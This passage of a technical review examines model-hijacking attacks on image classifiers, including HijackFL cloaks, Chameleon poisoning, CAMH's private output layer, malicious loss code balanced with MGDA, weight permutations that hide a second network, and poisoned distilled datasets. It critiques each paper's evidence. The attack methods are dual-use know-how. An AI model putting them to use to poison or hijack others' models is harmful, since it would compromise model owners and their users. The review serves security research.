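Englert and Lazić also proved that training can make reprogramming fail. This result concerns two-layer networks trained indefinitely on very cleanly separated data, where any two examples of the same class point in broadly the same direction and examples of different classes don't. For some new tasks, accuracy with any pattern at all is then at most

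½ + ½ exp(−2dτ² cos² θ),

where θ is the angle between the new task's direction and a direction fixed by the original training data. The result applies to tasks whose direction conflicts with the network's under the chosen label map. With 10,000 inputs, τ = 0.1 and cos θ = −0.2, the limit is 50.02%, which is guessing. But for a task direction picked at random, cos² θ is typically about 1/d. The limit is then about 80% or higher, so it doesn't force failure.

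Neither result describes a deep network trained on photographs. *Model Reprogramming Demystified* (2025) takes a different theoretical approach. It relates the original model to the reprogrammed one using the neural tangent kernel, a tool for analysing how a network's outputs change during training.

### HijackFL: one pattern per class

In federated learning, averaging in later honest updates removes the effect of poisoned ones, which gives an attacker a reason not to modify the model. HijackFL, the attack by Li and colleagues, therefore sends only honest updates. The attacker takes part in training, receives a copy of the shared model as any participant does, and uses it to train patterns that the paper calls *cloaks*.

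The attacker first chooses an original class for each hijacking class, such as "horse" for 7. To find features that the model strongly associates with "horse", the attacker starts with random noise and adjusts it until the model classifies it as a horse with at least 99% confidence. The adjusted noise's features, φ_horse, become the target for the 7s.

The attacker then trains a cloak δ₇ that moves the features of every 7 towards this target. Trained on 7s alone, the cloak can become so strong that the model answers "horse" whatever digit lies beneath it. HijackFL therefore holds one original class in reserve, say "truck", and trains the same cloak to send every other digit there. The loss is

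‖φ(x₇ ⊕ δ₇) − φ_horse‖ + 1.2 ‖φ(x_other ⊕ δ₇) − φ_truck‖,

where ⊕ blends the digit and the cloak in equal parts.

To read an unknown digit, the attacker blends it with each cloak in turn and sends every version to the model. If the digit is a 7, the model should classify the version with the 7 cloak as "horse" and the rest as "truck". When the answers conflict, the attacker compares the probabilities for all the classes except "truck" and takes the highest.

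The table gives hijacking accuracy on the final shared model. The hijacking tasks have nine classes for CIFAR-10 models and ten for the others.

| Original task | Hijacking task | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 92.75% | 59.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 75.45% | 50.60% |
| TinyImageNet-100 | MNIST | 79.84% | 61.56% |
| TinyImageNet-100 | GTSRB | 67.33% | 58.08% |

Poisoning reached only about 10% in the first of these ResNet-18 tests, and the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88.03% with or without HijackFL. The comparison is somewhat unfair to poisoning, which took place only at round 150. Training ran until round 200 and each participant takes part about once every ten rounds, so a persistent attacker could have sent several more poisoned updates. HijackFL's results depend heavily on the network. On the first pair of tasks, it scored more than 30 points lower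 with MobileNetV2 than with ResNet-18.

### What the extra patterns cost

HijackFL needs one query per hijacking class for every input. Classifying 10,000 images of nine kinds of digit therefore takes 90,000 queries, compared with 10,000 for a single frame. Classifying all 43 kinds of traffic sign would take 43 queries per image. The model would also need at least 44 outputs because HijackFL reserves one class, so class mismatch is slightly worse for HijackFL than for the simplest attack.

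Cloaks also become less effective as the model changes. Li and colleagues computed them at rounds 10, 50, 80, 100 and 150, and found that the later ones worked better on the final model. The model changed little after round 150, so the attacker's copy stayed close to the final version. Substantial further training by the owner would probably weaken the cloaks.

Li and colleagues also tried one cloak for all the hijacking classes, which would need only one query per picture. Accuracy on the nine digits fell to 12.46%, where guessing would give 11.1%. They treat this as a test of adversarial reprogramming, which uses one pattern for every class, and call the performance unacceptable.

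That conclusion is hard to square with the 95% or more that Elsayed and colleagues achieved with a single frame. Training seems to have collapsed. ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 both scored exactly 12.46% on nine digits and 11.35% on all ten. Those scores match the share of 1s in MNIST's test set, which is 1,135 of the 10,000 digits, or 12.46% if the 5s are left out, so both models probably labelled every picture a 1.

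The two attacks also differed in scale. Elsayed and colleagues trained frames of about 266,000 numbers for at least 60,000 steps, on networks with 1,000 outputs. Li and colleagues trained each HijackFL cloak, which has 3,072 numbers, for 100 steps. A single pattern may well be too little to give a small ten-class model a new task, but the HijackFL test doesn't show this.

### How close patterns come to fine-tuning

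Much recent work on visual reprogramming, also called visual prompting, uses CLIP, which matches images to captions. CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so someone with a new task can write a caption for each new class and doesn't need a label map. But CLIP was designed to sort images by new captions, so using it for a new task is less clearly hijacking than making an animal classifier classify digits.

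Methods that change only the inputs are usually compared with *fine-tuning*, which retrains the model's own weights for the new task. *Enhancing Visual Prompting through Expanded Transformation Space and Overfitting Mitigation* (Enomoto, 2025) makes this comparison on 12 datasets, using the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP. Its method, ACAVP, learns how to resize, rotate and recolour each picture and what pattern to put around it. Enomoto also varied the training pictures at random because larger patterns tended to overfit.

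| Method | Average of 12 | SVHN | GTSRB | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with captions only | 53.1% | 15.3% | 18.2% | 61.6% |
| Basic trained border | 78.4% | 91.6% | 91.4% | 67.8% |
| AutoVP | 81.5% | 92.9% | 92.5% | 82.7% |
| ACAVP | 83.2% | 91.8% | 92.0% | 89.4% |
| New final layer on CLIP's features | 82.6% | 65.4% | 85.8% | 96.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 87.4% | 95.7% | 98.9% | 97.4% |

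By these averages, the gap to fine-tuning has shrunk from 9.0 points with a basic border to 4.2 points with ACAVP. But the fine-tuning figures may be too low. Enomoto took them, and those for the new final layer, from earlier papers, and fine-tuning did worse than the new layer on five of the datasets, although it should be able to do at least as well. Taking the better of the two on each dataset gives an average of 89.1%, which is 5.9 points above ACAVP.

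The patterns helped most on house numbers and traffic signs, which CLIP could barely classify from captions alone. On these images, they were more accurate than a new final layer, because changing the picture changes the features CLIP computes, while a new layer can only use the existing features. On photographs of food, which CLIP already classified well, every pattern slightly reduced accuracy.

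The same contrast appears when there are only 16 labelled pictures per class. In *Understanding Model Reprogramming for CLIP via Decoupling Visual Prompts*, Cai, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained three patterns for each task, each tied to a different kind of description, such as a flower's shape or colour. Their method builds on *Attribute-based Visual Reprogramming for Vision-Language Models* (2025), which replaced fixed caption templates with descriptions of each class. On a larger CLIP model, ViT-B/16, the three patterns averaged 80.1% accuracy over 11 datasets, against 78.5% for the earlier method and 74.4% for a basic overlay.

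Without any pattern, the average fell to 67.0%. Most of the loss came from a few datasets. Accuracy dropped from 93.9% to 45.9% on satellite images (EuroSAT), but by less than two points on pet breeds. *Reprogramming Vision-Language Models via Structured Prompt Reparameterization* (2026) reports further gains over earlier methods, mostly on tasks with many similar classes, by modelling how classes relate to one another.

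### When the outputs already contain the answer

These results may be partly due to how researchers read the model's outputs. YORO, the linear label map that needs only one pass through the labelled data, also works on CLIP if it uses the image's similarity to each description as a score. Li and colleagues, a different team from HijackFL's, tested it with 16 pictures per class. Averaged over four CLIP models, it scored 77.2% without a trained pattern, compared with 71.4% for a version of Cai and colleagues' method with trained patterns.

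Adding a pattern and training it for 20 passes gave YORO 77.0%, so on average the pattern contributed nothing. On the flower dataset, YORO reached 94.0% in 17 seconds, while Cai and colleagues' method took over an hour to reach 80.9%. Satellite images were an exception, and on ViT-B/32, trained patterns still did better, at 88.5% against YORO's 82.3%.

An ordinary ImageNet classifier shows the same thing on CIFAR-10. With YORO's label map and no trained pattern, a frozen ResNet-18 classified 86.9% of the photographs correctly, close to the 88.2% that He and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached when trained for the task. The best of Elsayed and colleagues' frames had reached 69.1% on larger networks. So the fixed features were good enough for photographs, and the earlier methods had not used much of the information in them.

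If the outputs don't separate the new classes, there may be a limit to how much any change to the input can help. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visual Prompting Reimagined* that patterns added to the input are inherently weaker than patterns added to a network's inner layers. On ResNet-101, a pattern at the best inner layer was about five points more accurate than one at the input, with fewer numbers to train. Convolutional networks such as ResNet-101 did best with patterns in their deeper layers, while vision transformers, the other common design, did best with patterns in their earlier layers. An attacker who can only send pictures to someone else's service can't add patterns to any of these inner layers.

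## What does the original task lose when one model learns both?

Training the same weights for both tasks can reduce a model's accuracy on the original task, whereas changing only its inputs can't. The effect varies widely. In the main tests by Salem and colleagues, the change in original-task accuracy ranged from a loss of 3.8 percentage points to a gain of 3.8. The effect depends largely on how far the two tasks pull the weights in different directions and how much of the training goes to each.

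### One loss for two tasks

Training lowers a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. A model that learns both tasks lowers a combination of two losses:

L(θ) = L_orig(θ) + λ L_hijack(θ).

Here θ stands for all the model's weights, L_orig is the average loss on the owner's examples, and L_hijack is the average loss on the attacker's. The constant λ sets how much the hijacking task counts. If λ is 0, the model learns only the owner's task.

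An attacker who controls training can choose λ directly, while one who can only add data sets it through the share p of training examples they supply. The average loss over the whole training set is (1 − p)L_orig + pL_hijack, and dividing by 1 − p gives the joint loss with λ = p/(1 − p). Salem and colleagues' 10,000 digits added to 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs therefore correspond to λ = 0.2, and 40,000 digits correspond to λ = 0.8.

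### When the tasks pull in different directions

Each training step moves the weights slightly against the loss's gradient, which has one entry per weight. Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradient is (1, 0) for the original loss and (−0.6, 0.8) for the hijacking loss. Lowering the first weight then helps the original task but hurts the hijacking task. The second weight affects only the hijacking task.

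The gradient of the joint loss is (1 − 0.6λ, 0.8λ). The table shows roughly how each loss changes after a step of 0.1 times that gradient.

| λ | Joint gradient | Change in original loss | Change in hijacking loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.7, 0.4) | −0.07 | +0.01 |
| 1 | (0.4, 0.8) | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| 2 | (−0.2, 1.6) | +0.02 | −0.14 |

Both losses fall for any λ between 0.6 and about 1.67, including λ = 1. At λ = 2, the hijacking task influences the first weight more than the original task does, so the step raises that weight and the original loss rises.

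Khosrowshahli, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model Learning*, prove the general rule. If g_o and g_h are the two gradients, a sufficiently small step raises the original loss whenever

‖g_o‖² + λ g_o · g_h < 0.

The first term is never negative, so two tasks can conflict somewhat without harm if λ is small. The rule covers only a single step, and a loss that rises on one step may fall later.

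In *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, Gama and Grassi (2025) measured how far gradients conflict by taking the cosine of the angle between each task's gradient and the average of all the tasks' gradients. The cosine was about 0.7 in four networks that each learned two tasks. Two equally long gradients at right angles would give 0.71, so the two tasks' gradients seem to have been nearly independent. One of the four networks, which redrew two overlapping digits, still did about 20% worse than separate networks, so opposing gradients are probably not the only source of damage.

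### Limited capacity and shared averages

Interference can also come from limited capacity. A network has a fixed number of weights and features, and two tasks may need more of them than one. Gama and Grassi varied the size of a network that analysed street photographs and the demands on it. Replacing a ResNet-50 with a ResNet-18 hardly changed how much the tasks interfered. When they added a third task and raised the number of object classes from 7 to 19, weighting the tasks equally in training performed much worse than a method that balanced them. By analogy, a hijacking task with many classes should harm the original task more than one with few.

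The drop in accuracy on the original task may also depend on the model's starting weights. Training on Salem and colleagues' disguised faces lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.8 points, but the drop was less than one point when the owner's model was a GoogLeNet or VGG16 already trained on other photographs. GoogLeNet has fewer weights than ResNet-18, so its size can't explain the difference. Good features from earlier training may have reduced the conflict between the two tasks.

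Batch normalisation layers can also cause interference, because they subtract the current batch's average during training but use an average stored from training afterwards. Suppose a feature averages 2 on photographs and 6 on digits, with a standard deviation of 1 on each. If half the training batches contain only photographs and half only digits, the layer subtracts 2 from the photographs and 6 from the digits. But the stored average will be about 4, so a typical photograph will give −2 instead of 0 when the model is in use. Mixing both kinds of image in every batch avoids this discrepancy.

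### Choosing the weights at every step

The simplest way to manage the conflict between the two tasks is to try several fixed values of λ and keep the best. This requires training the model repeatedly and measuring its accuracy on both tasks, which not every attacker can do.

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) considers an attacker who adds malicious code to the software that computes the loss. The code runs on the owner's machine, and the attacker never sees the data or the finished model. A value of λ that works on one dataset may fail on another, and the attacker can't go back and try a different one.

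The malicious code therefore chooses new weights as training proceeds, using the *multiple gradient descent algorithm* (MGDA). For two tasks, MGDA finds the α between 0 and 1 that minimises

‖α g_o + (1 − α) g_h‖².

Unless this minimum is zero, a small enough step against the combined gradient lowers both losses. In the example with two weights, the gradients are equally long, so α is 0.5, which gives the same direction as λ = 1. If the hijacking gradient doubled to (−1.2, 1.6), a step against the unweighted sum of the two gradients would raise the original loss. MGDA would give the original task a weight of 0.70 and the hijacking task 0.30, for a combined gradient of about (0.35, 0.48). Both losses would then fall at the same rate.

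In one of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's tests, the owner's model counted the faces in a photograph, with five possible answers. Changing one pixel switched it to identifying which of four people was present, if any. Accuracy at counting fell only from 87.3% to 86.9%, while accuracy at identifying people rose from 4% to 62%.

In another test, the owner's model read two-digit handwritten numbers. One trigger made it multiply the digits and another made it add them, so training had to balance three losses.

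| Weights on the three losses | Reading | Multiplying | Adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task only | 95.76% | 0.99% | 9.59% |
| One third each | 94.48% | 94.03% | 93.13% |
| Chosen by MGDA | 96.04% | 95.47% | 95.17% |

The paper's text puts MGDA's advantage on the original task at 3% or more, but the table shows 1.56 points. The only fixed weights in the table are equal across tasks, so it doesn't show whether MGDA would beat weights the attacker had tuned.

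### Does balancing beat a tuned weight?

Recent research on ordinary multi-task learning suggests that elaborate balancing has little advantage over well-chosen fixed weights. Gama and Grassi compared the two on three problems. The table shows the average change in performance relative to a separate network for each task.

| Problem | Tasks | Equal weights | Other fixed weights | Best balancing method |
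|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying one digit and redrawing another | 2 | −9.0% | −3.3% | −2.1% |
| Analysing street photographs | 3 | −5.3% | +0.1% | +0.6% |
| Predicting properties of molecules | 11 | −135.7% | −53.7% | −53.6% |

Most of the gain came from abandoning equal weights, and adjusting the weights during training added little. However, Gama and Grassi got their fixed weights by averaging the ones a balancing method had chosen, so they still had to run that method first. Fixed weights were also less reliable. One set for the molecules gave results from about −50% to −95%.

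*AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025) searched for fixed weights directly. On each of three datasets, the best of 20 sets of weights had a better average score than every existing balancing method tested. On street photographs, it did 1.4% better than separate networks. The best of the existing methods did 0.9% better, and MGDA did 22.9% worse. Choosing the best of 20 runs favours fixed weights, and this could explain their lead on two of the datasets, where the margin was small.

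Khosrowshahli and colleagues found that results depended heavily on the balancing method and the problem. They treated each class of an image dataset as a separate objective and made some classes much rarer than others. On CIFAR-10, the best versions of MGDA were 0.8 to 2.2 points more accurate than fixed weights, but on CIFAR-100, MGDA was up to 17 points less accurate. Across all their experiments, balancing increased running time by 2% to 64%.

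Their most striking gain was on a model that reconstructs pictures of faces, where one version of MGDA cut a standard error score from 79.0 to 46.6. But that version's steps pointed in the same direction as steps taken with fixed weights and differed only in length. A different step size might therefore have worked as well without balancing.

Searching for fixed weights takes more training runs as the number of tasks grows. *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) needed 108 runs to cover 36 combinations of weights for three tasks at three learning rates. A hijacker with one hidden task has only λ to tune. If they can train the model repeatedly, a simple search should do about as well as MGDA, whose main advantage is needing only one attempt. CAMH, the attack by He and colleagues, instead alternates between the two tasks during training.

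None of this research on balancing involved hijacking. Ordinary multi-task networks also usually give each task its own output layers, whereas a hijacked model often has to use the same outputs for both tasks.

### Giving each task its own arrangement of the weights

Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020), in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, let two tasks share the same numbers but use them in different places. A secret key generates a permutation π for each layer, which rearranges that layer's weights. For example, if the weights are (3, −1, 2), the second arrangement might be (2, 3, −1). Training minimises

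L_orig(θ) + L_hijack(θ_π),

where θ_π is the rearranged network. At each step, the training code computes a gradient for each arrangement, puts the second one back in the original order and adds the two.

Both tasks still use every parameter, but in unrelated roles. This probably reduces conflict, because the entries of the two gradients are paired at random. The cosine of the angle between two random lists of a million numbers that average zero is typically about 0.001 in size, so neither gradient opposes the other much.

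The table gives test accuracy for a ResNet-50 that learned one, two or four tasks in this way.

| Dataset | Alone | With one other task | With three other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.45% | 94.00% to 94.36% | 93.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.14% | 75.15% to 75.46% | 74.89% |
| SVHN | 97.94% | 97.74% to 98.00% | 97.73% |
| GTSRB | 97.61% | 97.25% to 97.41% | 97.52% |

A model's capacity still limits how much it can learn without losing accuracy. When Guo and colleagues trained ten arrangements of one ResNet-50's weights on the same dataset, each lost about 1.5 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on CIFAR-100. The smaller ResNet-18 lost more.

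These results also relied on separate batch normalisation averages for each arrangement. An inspector who found several sets of averages would know that the file contained hidden tasks. Guo and colleagues therefore tried *group normalisation*, which needs no stored averages. Adding one task then lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by at most 0.9 points, but adding three lowered it by 3.3.

A more basic limitation is that a hijacker needs a copy of the model's weights to use the hidden task. Someone who sends pictures to a hosted model always gets answers from the original arrangement of the weights, so the method wouldn't let an outsider run a second task on the owner's servers. Guo and colleagues present it as a way to smuggle a model out of a company inside an innocent-looking file. The method also doesn't solve class mismatch, since the network needs at least as many outputs as the hidden task has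 classes.

In another experiment, they trained a network only on CIFAR-100, then rearranged its weights to match a separate CIFAR-10 network as closely as possible. The rearranged network classified 90.6% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 93.35% for the separate CIFAR-10 network. The original task lost nothing, because its weights had never changed. But rearranging the weights requires a list of positions for millions of them, which takes up about as much space as a second model, so most of the hidden model is stored in the list.

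### How much does poisoning less data help?

An attacker who can only add data can limit the harm to the original task mainly by adding less. On an easy hijacking task, this doesn't make the hijacking less effective, since 10,000 disguised digits worked as well as 40,000.

Salem and colleagues found a trade-off between hijacking accuracy and original-task accuracy when the hijacking data were faces. Halving the number of disguised CelebA images from 40,000 to 20,000 lowered the poisoning rate from 44% to 28% and the implied λ from 0.8 to 0.4. Hijacking accuracy fell 10.5 points, from 73.7% to 63.2%, while original-task accuracy rose from 85.9% to 86.7%, recovering 0.8 of the 3.8 points it had lost.

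Their test with 10,000 host photographs casts doubt on how much the number of faces contributed to this. It used all 40,000 faces, yet original-task accuracy was even higher, at 87.4%, and hijacking accuracy fell less, to 65.8%.

Reducing the number of images lowers λ, but it also gives the model fewer different faces to learn from, which could reduce hijacking accuracy even if each face counted for more. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could keep 20,000 faces and double their weight in the loss.

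### Why extra data can help the original task

When the owner's model classified faces, poisoning improved it by 1.2 points with digits and 3.8 points with disguised CIFAR-10 photographs. Salem and colleagues attribute this to *regularisation*, meaning anything that stops a model from fitting its training examples too closely. A model can memorise quirks of particular faces that don't help it classify new ones, and using the same weights for another task makes this memorisation harder.

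Guo and colleagues' experiments offer some support. Their two arrangements share no features, so features learned for one task cannot help with the other. Still, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 75.1% to 76.4% when the second task was to estimate the digits in house numbers as quantities. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training photographs per class, so a ResNet-50 could plausibly overfit. The gains with other second tasks were too small to distinguish from chance.

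Longer training could also explain part of the improvement on CelebA. Adding 40,000 images to 40,000 faces doubles the number of steps in each pass through the data. If the clean and poisoned models were trained for the same number of passes, the poisoned one was trained for twice as many steps.

The size of the gain also depends on how well the owner trained the clean model. Gama and Grassi describe earlier work in which equal weights became competitive with balancing methods once researchers added standard regularisation. Regularisation might also have improved the clean CelebA model without any poisoned data. An owner whose model is already well regularised would probably gain less from an attacker's images.

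### Hijacking through a small synthetic dataset

In March 2026, Shi and colleagues described Osmosis Distillation, an attack that needs far fewer images. It exploits *dataset distillation*, which compresses a large training set into a small synthetic one so that others can train models quickly. The attacker publishes a distilled dataset containing a hidden task, and the victim uses it to adapt a pretrained network.

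The attack first blends hijacking images into original ones, using Chameleon's losses. It then cuts the blended images into patches, selects the most realistic patches and joins four of them into each synthetic image. The space in an image limits how much the attack can fit into it, much as the number of weights limits what a network can learn. One patch per image carried too little information for either task, and with 25 per image, the patches were so small that accuracy on the original task nearly collapsed.

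Finally, the attack adjusts the synthetic images so that they train a network in nearly the same way as the full set of blended images. Let θ_start and θ_later be a network's weights at two points in training on the full set, and let θ_small be the weights it reaches from θ_start by training on the synthetic set. The attack minimises

‖θ_small − θ_later‖² / ‖θ_start − θ_later‖².

A value of 0 means the small set takes the network to exactly the same weights, and a value of 1 means the network ends up no closer to them than it started.

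With 50 synthetic images per class, hijacking accuracy was above 96% on ten-class tasks and above 64% on 100-class tasks. Some variations did slightly worse, such as 60.2% on a task with 100 ImageNet classes, using a different feature network and a VGG16 as the victim's model. With 25 images per class, hijacking accuracy on ten-class tasks was above 84%, but original-task accuracy fell.

Original-task accuracy differed by at most 1.52 percentage points from that of a clean model trained on distilled data. But that clean model is weak. In one test with CIFAR-10 as the original task and MNIST as the hijacking task, the hijacked ResNet-18 classified 67.8% of photographs and 98.8% of digits correctly. A ResNet-18 trained by He and colleagues on the full CIFAR-10 training set reached 88.2%. The victim therefore loses about 20 points by training on 500 synthetic images, so such a dataset would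 appeal only to someone who valued fast training over accuracy. The hijacking task adds little to that loss.

A victim might also mix in real photographs. Hijacking accuracy fell only slightly when up to half of the training set was real, but dropped sharply above 70%, where accuracy on the original task also improved most. With 500 synthetic images, a 70% share would be about 1,170 real photographs, out of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. A victim with a few thousand labelled photographs could therefore weaken the attack considerably.

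Shi and colleagues compared their attack, Osmosis Distillation, with Chameleon and CAMH, limiting the latter two to half of their usual training data. Osmosis Distillation had the highest hijacking accuracy throughout, and the other two damaged the original task much more. The result for Chameleon is surprising, because Salem and colleagues' version lost only half a point on CIFAR-10 when it hid digits, and half of CIFAR-10 is still 25,000 photographs. The reduced training data may have hurt Chameleon, or Shi and colleagues' version may have worked less well than Salem and colleagues' version.

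Osmosis Distillation's subtitle, "with the fewest samples", is accurate for the number of images but not for the attacker's share of the data. Unless the victim adds real photographs, the 500 synthetic images are the entire training set, so the poisoning rate is 100%, compared with 17% for Salem and colleagues' 10,000 digits. Osmosis Distillation therefore suits an attacker who can persuade someone to adopt a whole dataset, while Chameleon suits one who can contribute only part of it.

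## Do an added output layer, input noise and alternating training overcome all three obstacles?

He and colleagues designed Category-Agnostic Model Hijacking (CAMH) to overcome all three obstacles. It uses a private output layer for class mismatch, noise added to the attacker's images for data mismatch, and alternating training to protect the original task. Their hijacked models kept about 98% or more of a clean model's accuracy on the original task, and most reached at least 85% of a clean model's accuracy on the hijacking task. It's much less clear that the three remedies caused these results, because on the one pair of datasets where He and colleagues removed the layer and the noise, the model did nearly as well without them.

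### A private layer that turns n scores into m

The model produces its n logits, z = f(x), as usual. During training, the attacker attaches one more fully connected layer, which He and colleagues call the *synchronized optimization layer*. It computes

s = Vz + c,

where V is a table of m × n weights and c is a list of m constants. The result is one score for each hijacking class, and the attacker picks the class with the highest.

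Only the attacker has this layer, so ordinary users' images never pass through it. To hijack a ten-class model for 43 kinds of traffic sign, the attacker needs to store only 473 parameters (43 × 10 + 43), compared with about 11 million in a ResNet-18. The model that the owner hosts still does nearly all the computation needed to recognise a sign.

The layer also removes the need for a label map. In the simplest attack, the model has to give "horse" the highest logit when it sees a handwritten 7. With the private layer, the model can produce any pattern of logits for the 7 that V can distinguish from the patterns for other digits, regardless of which class has the highest logit.

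Since the model's own final layer is z = Wφ(x) + b, the attacker's scores are

s = V(Wφ(x) + b) + c = (VW)φ(x) + (Vb + c).

The private layer therefore amounts to a second output layer on the same features, except that each sign's list of weights must be a weighted combination of the ten lists in W. An ordinary output layer for 43 signs could give each sign any list of weights. Training can adjust W to suit both tasks, but having only ten logits still limits how well the private layer can separate a large number of classes.

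### One pattern of noise for every image

The attacker also trains a single pattern of noise, δ, and adds it to every hijacking image, both in training and when querying the finished model. He and colleagues choose δ to minimise

L_orig(θ) + L_hijack(θ, V, c, δ),

where θ stands for the model's weights, as before. They present this as a balance between the two tasks. But the owner's images never receive the noise, so L_orig is the same for every δ, and only the hijacking loss affects the choice.

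He and colleagues describe the noise as a way to bring the attacker's data closer to the original data. But the loss doesn't measure that closeness, and adding one fixed pattern to every image can do little to achieve it. For any two images, (x₁ + δ) − (x₂ + δ) = x₁ − x₂, so the noise can shift the average of the attacker's images but can't change how they differ from one another. For example, colour photographs of house numbers would still vary in ways that handwritten digits don't.

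The noise might also help the model tell the two tasks apart. A network's first layer is linear, so δ adds the same pattern to that layer's output for every hijacking image and for none of the owner's. A model trained on both kinds of image could learn to recognize this pattern. He and colleagues don't test this explanation or measure the distance between the datasets with and without the noise.

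### Which weights does the inner loop change?

The remedy for damage to the original task is *dual-loop optimization*, which alternates between the two datasets. He and colleagues give the algorithm in the appendix to a longer version of the paper. The noise starts at zero, and each pass then has three steps:

1. The outer loop adjusts the model's weights θ to lower L_orig on the owner's data.
2. The inner loop adjusts the private layer, V and c, to lower L_hijack on the attacker's data.
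3. The inner loop adjusts the noise δ to lower L_hijack as well.

These steps never update the model's own weights, θ, on the hijacking data. But He and colleagues write in the main text of both versions, including the one published at AAAI in 2025, that the inner loop adjusts θ along with the private layer, so the steps and the main text describe different attacks.

If the appendix is right, CAMH is a form of adversarial reprogramming with a linear label map. The model would be an ordinary clean one, so the original task couldn't suffer. The attacker also wouldn't need to control training and could fit the layer and the noise to someone else's finished model. If the main text is right, one set of weights learns both tasks, and the original task could suffer.

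The results fit the main text much better than the appendix's algorithm. In one test, He and colleagues used neither the added output layer nor input noise, and an MNIST model still classified about 88% of SVHN's house numbers correctly. The appendix's algorithm would not have trained any part of that model on house numbers, and a model trained only on white handwritten digits is very unlikely to classify colour street photographs so well.

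If the inner loop does train θ, alternating training is similar to ordinary joint training. A small step against the gradient of one loss, then an equally small step against the gradient of the other, changes the weights almost exactly as one step against the gradient of their sum would. Over many steps, the relative number of batches from each dataset then sets λ, the weight on the hijacking task. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 50,000 training images each, λ would be about 1.

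This is only an approximation, because the weights can change a lot during a full pass and training favours the dataset used last. The procedure also does not detect or correct conflicts between the two gradients. If each batch comes from only one dataset, batch normalisation layers can end up with stored averages that suit neither dataset.

### What makes m greater than n possible

CAMH assumes that the attacker controls training, keeps the private layer and the noise, and receives logits from the deployed model. The logits make m > n possible, because a service that returned only class names would again limit how many classes the attacker can distinguish.

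He and colleagues present CAMH as the first attack to lift that limit, but SnatchML, by Ghorbel and colleagues, also lifts it, without any control of training. Control of training improves accuracy because the attacker can shape the logits to separate the hijacking classes. On CIFAR-100's hundred classes, SnatchML reached 6% accuracy from a CIFAR-10 model's logits, compared with about 40% for CAMH. Training control doesn't account for the whole gap, because the networks differed and CAMH's trained layer makes better use of logits than SnatchML's comparison of distances.

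A service that returned probabilities instead of logits would probably be only a minor obstacle, because the attacker could train the private layer on the logarithms of the probabilities, which differ from the logits by the same amount for all n classes. Rounded scores, or scores for only the top few classes, would give the layer less information. He and colleagues test none of these cases.

They also don't test what happens if the owner retrains the model after receiving it. A company that downloads a model from a marketplace will often adapt it to its own data before using it, and the private layer fits one particular set of weights.

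### What the experiments found

He and colleagues report accuracy as a ratio to a clean model's accuracy, called the camouflage ratio for the original task and the exploitability ratio for the hijacking task. The table shows the ResNet-18 accuracies converted back from these ratios.

| Original task | Hijacking task | Original-task accuracy, clean → hijacked | Hijacking accuracy | Exploitability ratio |
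|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SVHN | 99.2% → 99.2% | 90.4% | 94.7% |
| MNIST | GTSRB | 99.2% → 99.0% | 58.9% | 63.5% |
| SVHN | MNIST | 95.5% → 94.9% | 98.2% | 98.9% |
| SVHN | GTSRB | 95.5% → 94.2% | 78.8% | 85.0% |
| GTSRB | MNIST | 92.7% → 90.9% | 95.5% | 96.3% |
| GTSRB | SVHN | 92.7% → 92.2% | 90.0% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 61.6% → 62.7% | 80.6% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.2% → 86.0% | 40.2% | 65.4% |

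Accuracy on the original task fell by at most 2.1 points, and in one case it rose by 1.1. An owner who tested such a model would have little reason to reject it. However, the camouflage ratio makes the damage look small when the original model was nearly perfect. With traffic signs hidden in an MNIST model, the ratio was 99.73%, but the error rate on handwritten digits rose by about a third, from 0.78% to about 1.05%.

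Only three rows have more hijacking classes than the model has outputs. The clearest test is CIFAR-100 hidden in a CIFAR-10 model, where CAMH was right 40% of the time, four times the limit for an attacker with only class names. But its accuracy was about a third lower than a separate model's. The margin over the limit is harder to judge for GTSRB, because some signs are far more common than others.

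He and colleagues argue that CAMH can handle either extra classes or dissimilar data, and struggles only when it faces both, as when an MNIST model is hijacked to classify traffic signs.

The SVHN model supports part of this argument. It also has ten outputs and was hijacked to classify the same 43 signs, yet its exploitability ratio was 85%, more than 21 points higher, so the number of classes can't explain the gap. Like GTSRB, SVHN consists of colour photographs taken in the street, and features that are robust to blur and uneven lighting should help with both.

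The CIFAR pair is evidence against the rest of the argument, because its photographs are similar and the exploitability ratio was still only 65%.

He and colleagues state in the introduction that exploitability exceeded 85% even with four times as many hijacking classes as original ones. The SVHN model with 43 signs fits that description, allowing for rounding, but exploitability for the MNIST model, which has the same ratio of classes, was well below 85%.

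In the CAMH paper's comparison, CAMH did better than the Chameleon attacks on both pairings of MNIST with SVHN. But the Chameleon attacker could only add 20,000 disguised images to the owner's data, while the CAMH attacker trained the model and read its logits. The comparison shows how valuable that extra access is, but it is weak evidence of which method is better designed.

### More classes, less data, larger networks

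He and colleagues varied the number of classes by drawing 20, 40, 60 or 80 at random from CIFAR-100 and pairing each selection with CIFAR-10. When CIFAR-10 was the hijacking task, the model had more outputs than the hijacking task needed, and they report exploitability ratios above 90%. When CIFAR-10 was the original task, the ratio fell as the number of hijacking classes grew.

Accuracy must have fallen more steeply than the ratio, because the ratio already adjusts for the drop in a clean ResNet-18's accuracy, from 75.3% on 20 of the classes to 63.3% on 80. Going from 20 to 80 classes also quadrupled the number of training images, since each CIFAR-100 class has 500, but the extra data did not make up for the extra classes.

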